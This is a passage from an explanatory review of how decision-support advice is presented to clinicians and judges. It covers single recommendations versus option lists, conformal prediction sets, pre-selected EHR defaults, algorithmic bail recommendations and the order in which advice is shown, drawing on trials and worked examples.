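| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians had about twice the odds of making an optimal decision when shown a single recommendation as when shown options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). This was the only significant difference between the formats. The single recommendation also did better than the list of options to consider, but that difference could have been due to chance. No format significantly beat physicians working alone, and the single recommendation's lead over them was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077).

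Even the significant result needs some caution. The analysis planned before data collection compared the full seven-point ratings, and there the single recommendation was only just significantly better than the options-to-avoid format (p = 0.049). By contrast, a supplementary analysis that used a looser standard for a good decision and adjusted for the quality of the advice did put the single recommendation significantly ahead of unaided physicians. The study used only six cases, so a different selection of patients might have changed the order of the formats.

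The last column of the table is more surprising. Physicians shown a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it, so they must often have chosen something better.

### Advice adaptation

The researchers classified each decision by placing the plans on a grid, with fluid choices (from diuretics to more than a litre) along one side and vasopressor choices along the other. A decision can match the plan the system mentioned or be adjacent to it, meaning the same on one side of the grid and one step away on the other. Anything else counts as "other". If the system recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the same fluid with one vasopressor is adjacent, while a diuretic with several vasopressors is "other".

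Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests some over-reliance. They chose adjacent plans less often than unaided physicians when the advice was good (21.3% against 48.7%) and more often when it was poor (38.8% against 25.5%). This increase with poor advice was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was.

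Sivaraman and colleagues describe advice adaptation, in which a physician sees a plan that differs from her own, looks at the patient again, and moves towards the plan without accepting all of it. Physicians tended to accept the advice about fluid and change the advice about vasopressors, as the researchers had also seen in earlier interviews.

In one case, a previously healthy 63-year-old woman had a kidney infection, very low blood pressure and faint crackles in her lungs. Physicians who saw the single recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to choose a conditional plan, in which she would get a vasopressor only if fluid did not work. The system could not have recommended this, because none of its twelve plans was conditional.

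When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away (odds ratio 48.4). This is only limited evidence that physicians repaired the advice, because the result partly reflects where the best plans happened to be. A small change to a poor recommendation will often fix it if the optimal plan is one step away, but will leave the patient with bad treatment if that plan is on the far side of the grid. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data, and they could not observe what physicians were thinking. Some may have reached an adjacent plan without considering the advice.

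Lists had a different effect. Physicians who saw options to consider chose a listed plan in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians. When the list was poor, the share still rose from 1.8% to 17.8%, and physicians did not shift noticeably towards adjacent plans. They seem to have treated the list as the full set of options, even when the best plan was not on it.

Their comments suggest why. Some were uncomfortable when the system listed conflicting plans, and one called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely to report that it had made them second-guess their own plan. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that a simple recommendation takes little effort to read and leaves more attention for the patient. Only six people complained of conflicting options and only seven wrote that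 the advice had made them rethink the case, so this explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Physicians' usability ratings did not differ significantly between the formats.

### Why the two trials differ

The primary care trial seems to favour lists and the sepsis trial a single recommendation, partly because the researchers counted different things. Altinger and colleagues counted how often physicians left an existing plan for one suggested on screen. On a similar measure in the sepsis trial, the list raised the share of physicians choosing a listed plan by 23 percentage points compared with unaided decisions, while the single recommendation raised the share choosing the recommended plan by 19. Lists changed physicians' choices in both trials, but only the sepsis researchers checked whether physicians switched to a better treatment.

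The options were also different. For a physician looking at three similar anti-inflammatories, the only real question is whether to prescribe one at all. If she does, she can choose any of the three. But two plans for a patient with sepsis may depend on opposite views of what is wrong with him. He needs more fluid if he has too little in his blood vessels, but he may need a diuretic if fluid is collecting in his lungs. Listing both plans leaves the hardest part of the decision to the physician and gives her no information that would settle it.

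It therefore seems reasonable to list alternatives when they are interchangeable, especially if the aim is to move clinicians away from a worse habit. When the alternatives conflict, the designer could show the strongest one first and let the clinician open the rest. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest this kind of arrangement, called progressive disclosure, and also propose marking cases the system has identified as complex, but neither trial tested this.

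### How a prediction set works

In both trials, the designers set the length of the list in advance. A system could instead show one option when it is confident and more when it is not. The usual method is conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a prediction set, a list of answers with a known chance of including the correct one.

Suppose a model estimates why a patient's blood pressure is low, and the hospital wants its list to contain the true cause 90% of the time. The hospital first collects 99 past patients whose true diagnosis it knows and whom the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases. For each one, it calculates a score:

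**score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis**

If the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.80, the score is 0.20. If it gave the true diagnosis only 0.05, the score is 0.95. A high score means the model was badly wrong about that patient.

The hospital then sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes one of them as a threshold. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, give the general rule. For n calibration cases, the position of the threshold in the sorted list is:

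**position = (n + 1) × desired coverage, rounded up**

With 99 cases and 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.85. When a new patient arrives, the system scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and shows those that score 0.85 or less, which are the diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives infection a probability of 0.55, heart failure 0.30, bleeding 0.10 and a blood clot in the lung 0.05, the physician sees infection and heart failure. If it gives infection 0.92, she sees only infection. If the four probabilities are 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.17, she sees all four, and she can see from the length of the list that the prediction is uncertain.

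The method works by ranking the new patient's score, calculated for his true diagnosis, with the other 99. If he comes from the same population as the calibration patients, his score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and whenever it is, the true diagnosis is on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are wrong, but a bad model produces longer lists.

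The hospital can ask for more certainty, but *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that this makes the sets larger. For 99% coverage, the threshold would be the highest of the 99 scores, so one very odd calibration patient could make every list long. Above 99%, there are too few calibration cases to set a threshold, so the system would have to list every diagnosis.

A list can also include a correct answer that a single prediction would have missed. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the list contained the true label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. For one patient with breast cancer, the list had three labels that differed on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of drugs, which indicated that clinicians should order another test before deciding on treatment. The 79.7% figure does not measure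 how often a clinician would have picked the right label from the list.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% guarantee is an average across patients, so the list can be less likely to include the true diagnosis for some of them. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 patients have common conditions and the other 100 have unusual ones. If the list includes the true diagnosis for 94% of the first group and 54% of the second, overall coverage is still 90%, but a physician who trusts the list equally for everyone will often miss the true diagnosis in the unusual patients. Cresswell and colleagues warn that coverage may also be lower in the cases with long lists, where the physician probably needs the most help.

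Hospitals can calibrate separately for different groups. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), which concerns Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, calculates a cutoff for each diagnosis from patients who have it. Good average coverage then no longer hides poor coverage of a rare condition, provided that the hospital has enough patients with that condition. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) accounted for which measurements were missing from intensive care records. Compared with a single calibration for everyone, this changed the sets of only 1% to 9% of patients on average, depending on the model and the data, although coverage could still differ between groups.

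The guarantee can also fail when a hospital uses a threshold calibrated elsewhere. If its patients differ from the calibration patients, a new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, and actual coverage can drop without any change on the screen.

Coverage counts all mistakes equally, although leaving out a dangerous diagnosis is much worse than leaving out a harmless one. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds sets that aim to limit severe errors, then checks whether there are enough data to support that limit. The data supported a limit of 5% in two of three medical imaging settings. They did not support a limit of 1% in any setting, and after full statistical correction there were too few severe cases to do so even if the system had made no errors. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, a hospital needs about 300 relevant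 cases in a row without an error, compared with about 59 for a rate below 5%.

The physician also has to turn a set of diagnoses into a treatment. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the best way to use a set "underdefined". If a set contains infection and heart failure, infection could be four times as likely as heart failure or about equally likely, and a physician might treat the patient differently in each case. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) proposes judging each action by its expected loss in the worst case that the coverage guarantee allows. If fluid would help with an infection but could be disastrous with heart failure, this rule would steer the physician towards a treatment that is tolerable for both. The patient could then get a less effective treatment even if heart failure was never very likely.

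A more basic problem with treatment plans is that calibration requires past cases with a known right answer. Hospital records show which treatment a patient received and how the patient did, but not which of the twelve sepsis plans would have been best. The researchers could use expert ratings instead, but then a 90% guarantee would mean only that the list usually contains a plan the experts rated highly.

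### Whether prediction sets help people choose

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets on members of the public. In the main experiment, 450 people each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. A third had no help, a third always saw the model's three most likely answers, and the rest saw a conformal set, which averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers depending on the task. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of list contained the correct answer, and participants could choose an answer that was not on the list.

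People shown conformal sets were significantly more accurate in all three tasks than people who always saw three answers. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. They were also significantly more accurate than people with no help. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

Much of the benefit came from cases where the conformal set contained a single answer. A list of three makes people choose even when the model is almost certain. With a version of the method that produced larger sets in the emotion task, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The conformal sets differed from the lists of three both in length and in showing people when the model was unsure, so the experiment can't show how much each difference helped.

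Participants seemed to trust the sets about as much as they should. The screen told them how often the set contained the right answer, and they chose from it at close to that rate. With lists of three, they chose from the list slightly more often than the stated rate. But in the object task, the model was poor at recognising some things, such as bandages and buckets, and people who saw its sets tended to do worse on these than people with no help.

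In two of the three tasks, the model's first answer was also more accurate than people using a conformal set. In the emotion task, the model alone was right 67.2% of the time. The sets improved people's decisions, but if accuracy were all that mattered, people would have done better to accept the model's first answer in those two tasks.

### Limiting the choice to the set

A designer could go further and stop people from choosing anything outside the set. This is no longer a nudge, because it removes options. But the benefit then depends less on how well people judge when to trust the system, since they cannot choose a bad answer that the system has ruled out.

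When a person must choose from a limited set of options, her accuracy is c × s, where c is the probability that the set contains the right answer and s is the probability that she picks it when it is there. The limit helps only if c × s is higher than her accuracy alone. Suppose she is right 70% of the time alone. If c is 0.95 and s is 0.80, the limit raises her accuracy to 76%. If c is 0.60, her accuracy cannot exceed 60%, however well she chooses.

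Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested the idea with 1,600 people who played a game about a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 squares, and at each step the player put out the fire in one burning square while the rest could spread. An AI agent scored every burning square from 0 to 1. The system let the player choose only squares whose scores were close to the highest, and faded out the others. The researchers varied how close a score had to be. The strictest setting left the player only the AI's first choice, and the loosest allowed any burning square.

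The best setting allowed squares within about 0.1 of the top score. With it, players did about 30% better than players without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The second gain is smaller but more interesting, because it means that people improved on an AI that was much better at the game than they were unaided. Straitouri and colleagues report that earlier systems for one-off classification had the same kind of success. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the approach to several experts who must all choose from a set.

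These action sets are not conformal sets and are not guaranteed to include the best action. The researchers chose how much freedom to give players by testing many settings on real people, with 400 games for each. That does little harm in a game, but in a hospital it would mean giving patients worse care during the search for the best setting. Straitouri and colleagues call their task a toy and say that high-stakes uses would also need to account for safety and fairness problems, which a good average score can hide.

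A limit of this kind would probably have done harm in the sepsis experiment. To estimate the effect of restricting physicians to the two or three options listed for consideration, the researchers kept only the unaided decisions that matched a listed plan. They estimated that restricted physicians would have made an optimal choice 31.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for physicians who saw the same lists but were free to ignore them. Under the limit, the woman with the kidney infection could not have received the conditional plan.

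## Defaults and pre-selected orders

When a box on the sepsis order form is pre-ticked, the physician can still choose any other plan. Even so, *Application of Nudges to Design Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Trinkley, 2025) ranks defaults highest and plain information lowest on a five-step scale of how strongly nudges change behaviour.

### Why defaults hold

Clinicians keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort. To change a pre-selected order, they have to click and decide what to order instead. A default can save much more work than that. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of referring a patient to palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and distress of serious illness. The oncologist has to notice that the patient is suitable, explain the referral and place the order. If the referral goes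 ahead by default and a nurse telephones the patient, the oncologist does none of this.

A clinician may also read a pre-ticked box as advice. She may think that somebody at the hospital chose the setting, presumably with a guideline in mind. That inference is reasonable if a committee of specialists chose it, but mistaken if the setting came with the software and nobody has reviewed it since.

A default also sets a reference point. People tend to compare other options with the one already in place, and they usually mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. A physician who removes a pre-selected vasopressor order and sees her patient get worse may blame herself more than if she had left the order in place with the same result. Omission bias, the tendency to worry more about harm from acting than about harm from failing to act, has a similar effect, because pre-selecting the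 order makes removing the drug, rather than ordering it, the act.

One hospital's results hint that defaults work mainly because people leave a form as they find it. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) describes how the hospital pre-selected a platelet count on the form that clinicians use after a platelet transfusion, then later removed the tick to check that it had caused the change in orders. Clinicians ordered the count after 7% of transfusions before the tick was added, 59.4% while it was there and 7.5% after it was removed. If the tick had convinced them that the test was worthwhile, some should have kept ordering it, but hardly any did.

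### When a default improves decisions

A simple model shows when this helps. Suppose clinicians accept the default without examining it in a share s of cases. The default is right for a share q of patients. In the remaining cases, clinicians decide as they would have done anyway and are right with probability b, their unaided accuracy. Then:

**accuracy with the default = s · q + (1 − s) · b**

Subtracting b gives the change in accuracy, s · (q − b). The default therefore improves accuracy only if it is right more often than the clinicians are (q > b).

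Let s = 0.4, q = 0.8 and b = 0.7. The default then raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.74. Among 1,000 patients, the default fits 800, and clinicians treat 656 of these correctly, compared with 560 without the default. The default does not fit the other 200. Clinicians alone would have treated 140 of them correctly, but with the default they treat only 84 correctly, because 40% of these patients get the wrong treatment from a default nobody examined. Accuracy in this group falls from 0.70 to 0.42.

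A hospital that tracks only the average would see 40 more correct decisions and miss the 56 patients who were made worse off. There are 96 gains and 56 losses, so the default does more harm than good if the average loss is more than about 1.7 times as large as the average gain. That could easily happen if the default is a routine drug and the patients it doesn't fit are allergic to it.

In the sepsis experiment described earlier, q was less than b. The system's top plan was optimal in 31.8% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians working alone. If the hospital had pre-selected that plan and physicians had accepted it unexamined 40% of the time, accuracy would have fallen to about 41%. Showing physicians the same plan as a recommendation did not lower their accuracy, so pre-selecting advice may be harmful even when displaying it is safe.

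The model leaves out the possibility that clinicians who accept a default unexamined may be more tired or less experienced than the rest. If so, q should be compared with the accuracy those clinicians would have had without the default, which may be well below the average. The model also assumes that the default doesn't affect clinicians who examine it, although it may still influence them as implied advice or as a reference point.

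Generic drugs are close to an ideal case for a default. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the branded product, so a default that selects it suits nearly everyone. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* (Nguyen, Kunta and colleagues, 2024) mentions allergies and gaps in insurance cover as reasons for a clinician to depart from a suggested order. A clinician or pharmacist can usually spot these.

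### Requiring a choice instead

A designer can also leave every box empty and require an answer before the form will close. The classic study of this approach, *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009), examined an American company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. In the economists' model, a required choice works best when people tend to put off the decision and their needs differ widely. If nearly everyone needs the same thing, a good default provides it with less effort.

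In the formula above, a required choice reduces s to zero, so accuracy is b. This protects patients whom a default would not have fitted, but it doesn't help clinicians who don't know the answer. It also takes time, and clinicians who have to answer too many questions may start answering carelessly, which lowers b. A required choice seems better than a pre-ticked order for a septic patient who may need either more fluid or a diuretic, but it would waste time for a test that almost every patient on a ward needs.

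*A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge (2023)* applies the idea to inpatients at high risk of dying within six months. The trial is registered for six hospitals in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The medical record prompts clinicians to either provide palliative care themselves or call in specialists. The main outcome is the number of days patients spend out of hospital over the following six months.

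### What happened when hospitals changed the default

All nine default changes in the review by Raban and colleagues moved care in the direction the hospital wanted, and some of the effects were very large.

| Change to the record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected a red cell measurement after red cell transfusions | 8.3% | 57.5% |
| Pre-selected a breathing test for patients admitted with asthma | 18.8% | 55.9% |
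| Added antiseptic mouthwash to the standard admission orders | 55.3% | 90.4% |
| Stopped including heart monitoring by default | 79.1% | 21.3% |

The percentages measure how often clinicians ordered each item, not how often patients needed it. If 79% of patients have heart monitoring under one setting and 21% under another, many must be getting it or going without it because of how the form is set up.

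Defaults can also determine which information doctors see. One hospital's laboratory stopped automatically reporting urine culture results for patients without a catheter. Doctors often give antibiotics when such a test finds bacteria, even if the patient has no symptoms and doesn't need them. The share of symptom-free patients given antibiotics in this situation fell by 36 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 15 to 57.

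After a default number of tablets was introduced for opioid prescriptions at hospital discharge, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3% and the share for 20 tablets fell from 22.8% to 16.1%, but the average number of tablets did not change significantly. A default quantity can lead some prescribers to give more and others to give less. If some would otherwise have given fewer than 10 tablets, their patients went home with more opioids, which would offset reductions for other patients.

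These studies are weak evidence about the size of the effects. Only one of the review's 18 studies had a low risk of bias, and it did not involve a default. The study of opioid prescriptions compared periods before and after the change, without random assignment, and Raban and colleagues judged its risk of bias to be serious. A hospital may change a form during a wider campaign, so other measures could account for part of the improvement. However, a campaign is unlikely to explain why orders for platelet counts rose when the test was pre-ticked and fell immediately when the tick was removed.

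### Randomised trials

Courtright and colleagues (2024) tested a default order for palliative care consultation, which clinicians could cancel, in 11 American hospitals. The patients were at least 65 and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The hospitals began with usual care and switched to the default at randomly assigned times. Among the 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, 43.9% of those with the default order received a consultation, compared with 16.6% of those under usual care. Consultations also happened about a day earlier with the default.

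The default did not shorten hospital stays overall, which was the trial's main aim, but it changed some care near the end of life. With the default, the odds that a patient left hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order were 1.40 times as high, and the odds of discharge to a hospice 1.30 times as high. Deaths in hospital were similar in the two groups.

HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* reports that doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders, yet only about half of the patients received a consultation, possibly because the hospitals had too few palliative care staff to carry out the orders. It also reports that patients who got a consultation because of the default spent almost 10% less time in hospital. That estimate covers only some of the patients and needs more assumptions than the comparison of the whole groups, which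 found no difference.

Clinicians were much less willing to accept a default for smokers with cancer. Jenssen, Schnoll and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster Randomized Pragmatic Clinical Trial Testing Behavioral Economic Implementation Strategies*, describe an earlier scheme at Penn Medicine that referred these patients to a tobacco treatment service by default. Referrals rose from zero to 34%, but clinicians declined more than 60% of the orders. The researchers suspected that many clinicians doubted they could help patients stop smoking, or assumed that patients would refuse.

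The researchers therefore designed a new prompt and tested it in a randomised trial with 246 clinicians and 2,146 patients. The prompt stated that treating tobacco dependence without delay can improve the results of cancer care, and had "send" pre-selected for the referral. Clinicians who chose "do not send" had to give a reason. With this prompt, 35.6% of patients received a referral or medication, compared with 13.5% under usual care. Messages sent to patients before their appointments made no difference, and only 55% of patients opened them.

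The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the pre-selected button, because the prompt also included a message and a demand for reasons. The button was also not strictly a default, because clinicians had to answer the prompt, whereas the palliative care order went ahead if they did nothing. The trial measured whether clinicians offered treatment, and patients who were referred did not necessarily stop smoking.

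A default can work against the designer when the aim is to stop a treatment, because an older patient who has taken a sleeping pill for years will usually keep taking it unless somebody intervenes. In a trial published in *JAMA*, Lauffenburger, Sung and colleagues (2026) tried to get doctors to intervene. The trial included 201 primary care physicians and 1,146 patients aged 65 or over who were taking sedatives or certain other drugs that guidelines advise older people to avoid.

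One group of physicians received a message at the patient's first visit asking them to begin discussing a reduction in medication, and a second at the next visit encouraging them to make it. Another group received a message at the first visit encouraging a reduction, then an inbox reminder four weeks later. Physicians stopped or tapered at least one drug for 36.8% of patients in the two-visit group, 34.3% in the reminder group and 26.8% under usual care.

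These messages were prompts rather than defaults, because the prescriptions continued if the physician ignored them. But they also made stopping easier. In her talk about the trial, *Impact of behavioral science-based electronic health record tools on deprescribing*, Lauffenburger (2026) describes an attached order set with dose-reduction schedules, patient instructions and orders for alternative treatments. The team had chosen the two designs from fourteen candidates in an earlier trial at a different health system. Confirming them in a new trial makes it less likely that they stood out in the first one only by chance.

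The benefit to patients is less clear. The messages had no significant effect on the total number of pills or the total dose that physicians prescribed. Lauffenburger suggests that physicians may have substituted one drug for another, and the estimates were also imprecise. In the reminder group, 3.9% of patients died (roughly 14 people), compared with 1.8% under usual care (roughly seven) and 1.4% in the two-visit group. There were too few deaths to tell whether the reminders contributed to the difference.

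### How far the reviews support nudges

Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of nudges in primary care records, including alerts and reminders as well as defaults. The nudges most often improved measures of clinicians' activity, such as documentation (30 of 38). They improved only 19 of 48 measures of whether patients received effective care, and one of seven clinical outcomes. No measure got consistently worse.

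Nudges also worked more often when they encouraged clinicians to do something (about 55% of studies reported an improvement) than when they encouraged them to do less of it (9%). Only 11 studies tested nudges to do less, but the difference makes the result for sleeping pills and similar drugs more impressive.

This review gives a less favourable picture than the hospital review, partly because its trials were randomised and partly because it covered many nudges weaker than defaults. This review also has weaknesses. In 37 of the trials, clinicians received something else, such as training, along with the nudge. Many trials had a moderate or high risk of bias, and their outcome definitions varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results.

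Published trials may also exaggerate the effects of nudges. *You can't nudge your way out of a clinical judgment problem*, an article by Joseph, a physician, for a health technology consultancy, cites an analysis of 126 trials run by the two largest American "nudge units", teams that test nudges in practice. The average effect in those trials was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Journals may be more likely to publish striking results, but the two sets of trials may also have tested different nudges. A hospital that copies a published default should probably expect a smaller effect than the original trial reported.

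### Defaults chosen for each patient

A hospital can try to raise q by letting an algorithm decide which patients get a default, an approach that has gone furthest in cancer care. Manz and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial of a machine learning model that estimated cancer patients' risk of dying. The estimates triggered messages prompting clinicians to hold serious-illness conversations, in which they ask patients about their goals and wishes for care. According to Parikh and colleagues, these text-message prompts reduced the use of cancer drugs at the end of life by 2.9 percentage points.

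A prompt still leaves the clinician to start a difficult conversation. Parikh and colleagues instead made referral to palliative care the default. Their trial randomized 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee and included 562 patients with advanced lung cancer or certain cancers of the digestive system. The algorithm used a points score based on national guidelines. Each Sunday it checked the patients with appointments in the coming week and flagged those whose scores suggested a need for palliative care.

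At the clinics with the default, the cancer clinician then received a message explaining the referral and could opt out by replying with a reason. If the clinician did not reply within 48 hours, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered an appointment. Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients. Of the other 265 patients, 166 agreed to a visit. Overall, 130 of the 296 patients (43.9%) saw a palliative care specialist within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% at the other clinics.

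Among the 179 patients who died during the trial, 6.5% of those at clinics with the default had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% at the other clinics. Guidelines count such late treatment as poor care. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and is based on 20 patients who received the drugs. Quality of life did not improve, but about half of the patients who answered the first survey did not complete the last one, so the trial could have missed a benefit.

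The low opt-out rate could mean that clinicians agreed with the referrals or that they didn't read the messages, so it does not show that the algorithm was nearly always right. The patients they opted out had similar recorded characteristics to the others. Clinicians may have known something that was not in the record, since the most common reason they gave was that the patient's symptoms were not severe enough. Patients were much more selective than clinicians, and 37% of those who received an offer turned it down.

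### When the default is wrong for the patient

Clinicians may examine a default less carefully if they believe an algorithm picked it for this patient. Clinicians know that a standard setting on a form is meant for the typical case, so they have a reason to check it when a patient is unusual. A personalised default can seem to be already adjusted for the patient's unusual features.

Suppose that an algorithm raises q from 0.8 to 0.9 in the earlier example, but clinicians now accept the default unexamined 70% of the time instead of 40%. Average accuracy rises from 0.74 to 0.84. The number of patients whom the default does not fit falls from 200 to 100, and the number of these treated wrongly falls from 116 to 79. But each such patient's chance of getting the right treatment drops from 42% to 21%, because clinicians examine the default half as often.

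The palliative care trial had safeguards against this. Before clinicians received any message, a member of the research team read each chart and removed patients whose scores were wrong, for example because the algorithm had recorded a risk factor that the patient did not have. The clinician and the patient could then each stop the referral. With these three checks, an unnecessary offer of palliative care does little harm. A pre-selected vasopressor order is more dangerous because a busy physician may leave it ticked, a patient in septic shock can't refuse it, and the drug may start to do harm within the hour.

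An algorithm that selects patients for a default also determines who is left out, which is harder to see. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may have missed patients with severe symptoms or overburdened carers, because the record contained little patient-reported information. Clinicians could still refer these patients, but might do so less often once they were used to the system finding candidates. A hospital would need to check a sample of unselected patients to find out whether any who needed a referral had been missed.

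Hospitals can also try to raise b. Joseph describes a trial in which 800 emergency physicians received either ordinary education or a video game that trained them to recognise which injured older people need a trauma centre. Physicians who received ordinary education failed to transfer 57% of the severely injured patients who should have gone, compared with 49% for those who played the game. The game did not increase unnecessary transfers. Its effect faded after about a month without practice, and deaths and readmissions did not fall. Unlike a better default, though, better judgement can help patients whom a default would not have fitted.

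### Recommendations that act as defaults

A recommendation can act as a default even when no option is pre-selected. Judges in Kentucky decide whether defendants can go home on lenient terms before trial. According to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), from the research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, judges already saw an algorithm's risk score for each defendant before June 2011. From that month, they also received a recommendation for defendants with scores below a cut-off, but not for those above it.

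Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. The judges knew the scores before and after the change, so they learned little about the defendant from the new recommendations. Even so, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. The judges did not have to click anything to reject a recommendation, so effort is an unlikely explanation. Albright suggests that the recommendations protected judges from blame, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended leniency.

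Evidence from judicial elections fits this account. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and the rate at which defendants got into trouble while awaiting trial changed little. An approaching election makes a mistake more damaging to the judge without making the algorithm more accurate.

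*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this kind of pressure mathematically. In the model, a judge must either detain or release a defendant. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble carries a loss D, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear in court carries a loss R. To minimize the expected loss, the judge should release the defendant when his chance of causing trouble is at most D / (D + R), which is 50% if the two losses are equal.

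The model then adds a personal cost, P, which the judge bears only if she releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and he causes trouble. After a recommendation to detain, her limit becomes:

**highest acceptable risk = D / (D + R + P)**

If D and R are both 1 and P is 2, the limit falls from 50% to 25%. A defendant with a 40% chance of causing trouble now stays in jail, although the judge would have released him if she had considered only the costs to him and the public. The 40% already includes everything she learned from the recommendation. She keeps him in jail to avoid a mistake that would be hard to defend, not because she misjudged the risk or failed to pay attention.

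McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the consequences with a simple example. The judge and the algorithm each have a separate clue about the defendant. Each clue is a number equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the defendant causes trouble if the two add up to at least 1. If wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing someone are equally bad, a judge working alone makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. When the algorithm recommends detention whenever its clue is above one half, and the judge isn't afraid to contradict it, her error rate falls to 12.5%. With P = 2, her error rate is about 14.1%. If she is so afraid of blame that she always follows a recommendation to detain, it is 18.75%.

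In this example, even the most fearful judge does better with the algorithm than without it, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. The danger is greatest in hard cases, where the judge remains unsure whatever she is told and fear of blame can determine her decision.

A clinician who wants to depart from a treatment recommendation is in a similar position. Some clinicians in the trauma experiment described earlier said they feared legal trouble if they did so. Making the box easier to untick would not help them much, and asking for a written reason might make matters worse, because it leaves a record that someone could later hold against them. The palliative care and tobacco trials both asked for reasons. This may have discouraged justified refusals as well as careless ones, but neither trial measured the difference.

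In the model, if judges are too reluctant to overrule one kind of recommendation, the algorithm should usually give it less often. If that recommendation is detention, for example, the algorithm might recommend release in some borderline cases where it would choose detention if the decision were its own.

The algorithm could also give no recommendation when it is unsure. The judge can then tell that the risk is intermediate, and can use what she has learned in court without contradicting a recommendation. Showing risk scores instead of recommendations may not have the same benefit, because a doctor can easily read a high score as a recommendation to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding even the score in borderline cases can improve decisions, although the judge then loses some information.

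These remedies are worthwhile only if the judge has good information of her own and uses it well, as the model assumes. In one group of bail judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked. Fear of blame would probably improve the decisions of most judges in that group, but it would do the most harm to the decisions of the few who overrode the algorithm well.

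## When advice appears and how hard it is to dismiss

Judges in Kentucky saw the algorithm's recommendation before they ruled on bail. It might have influenced them less if they had written down a decision first. An advisory system can present its advice before a clinician has judged the case or after she has committed to a view. It can also check her work and alert her only when it detects a problem. In each arrangement, the designer also decides how easily the clinician can dismiss the advice. She can ignore a note in the margin, but she has to close a pop-up, and some systems require her to give a reason for dismissing the advice before she can continue.

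### What each sequence costs

Advice that comes first can save time and introduce a treatment the clinician would not have considered. Its main drawback is anchoring, the tendency for later judgements to stay close to the first number or suggestion a person sees. If a physician sees a recommendation for a vasopressor before she has examined the septic patient, she may never find out what she would have done without it. Anchoring would make her more likely to accept both good and bad advice. That is useful mainly when the system is more accurate than she is, according to the earlier formula for net gain.

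If the advice comes second, a user can compare it with her own independent judgement. But she has to work through every case unaided first, and she may then defend the plan she has committed to. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Radiologists who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

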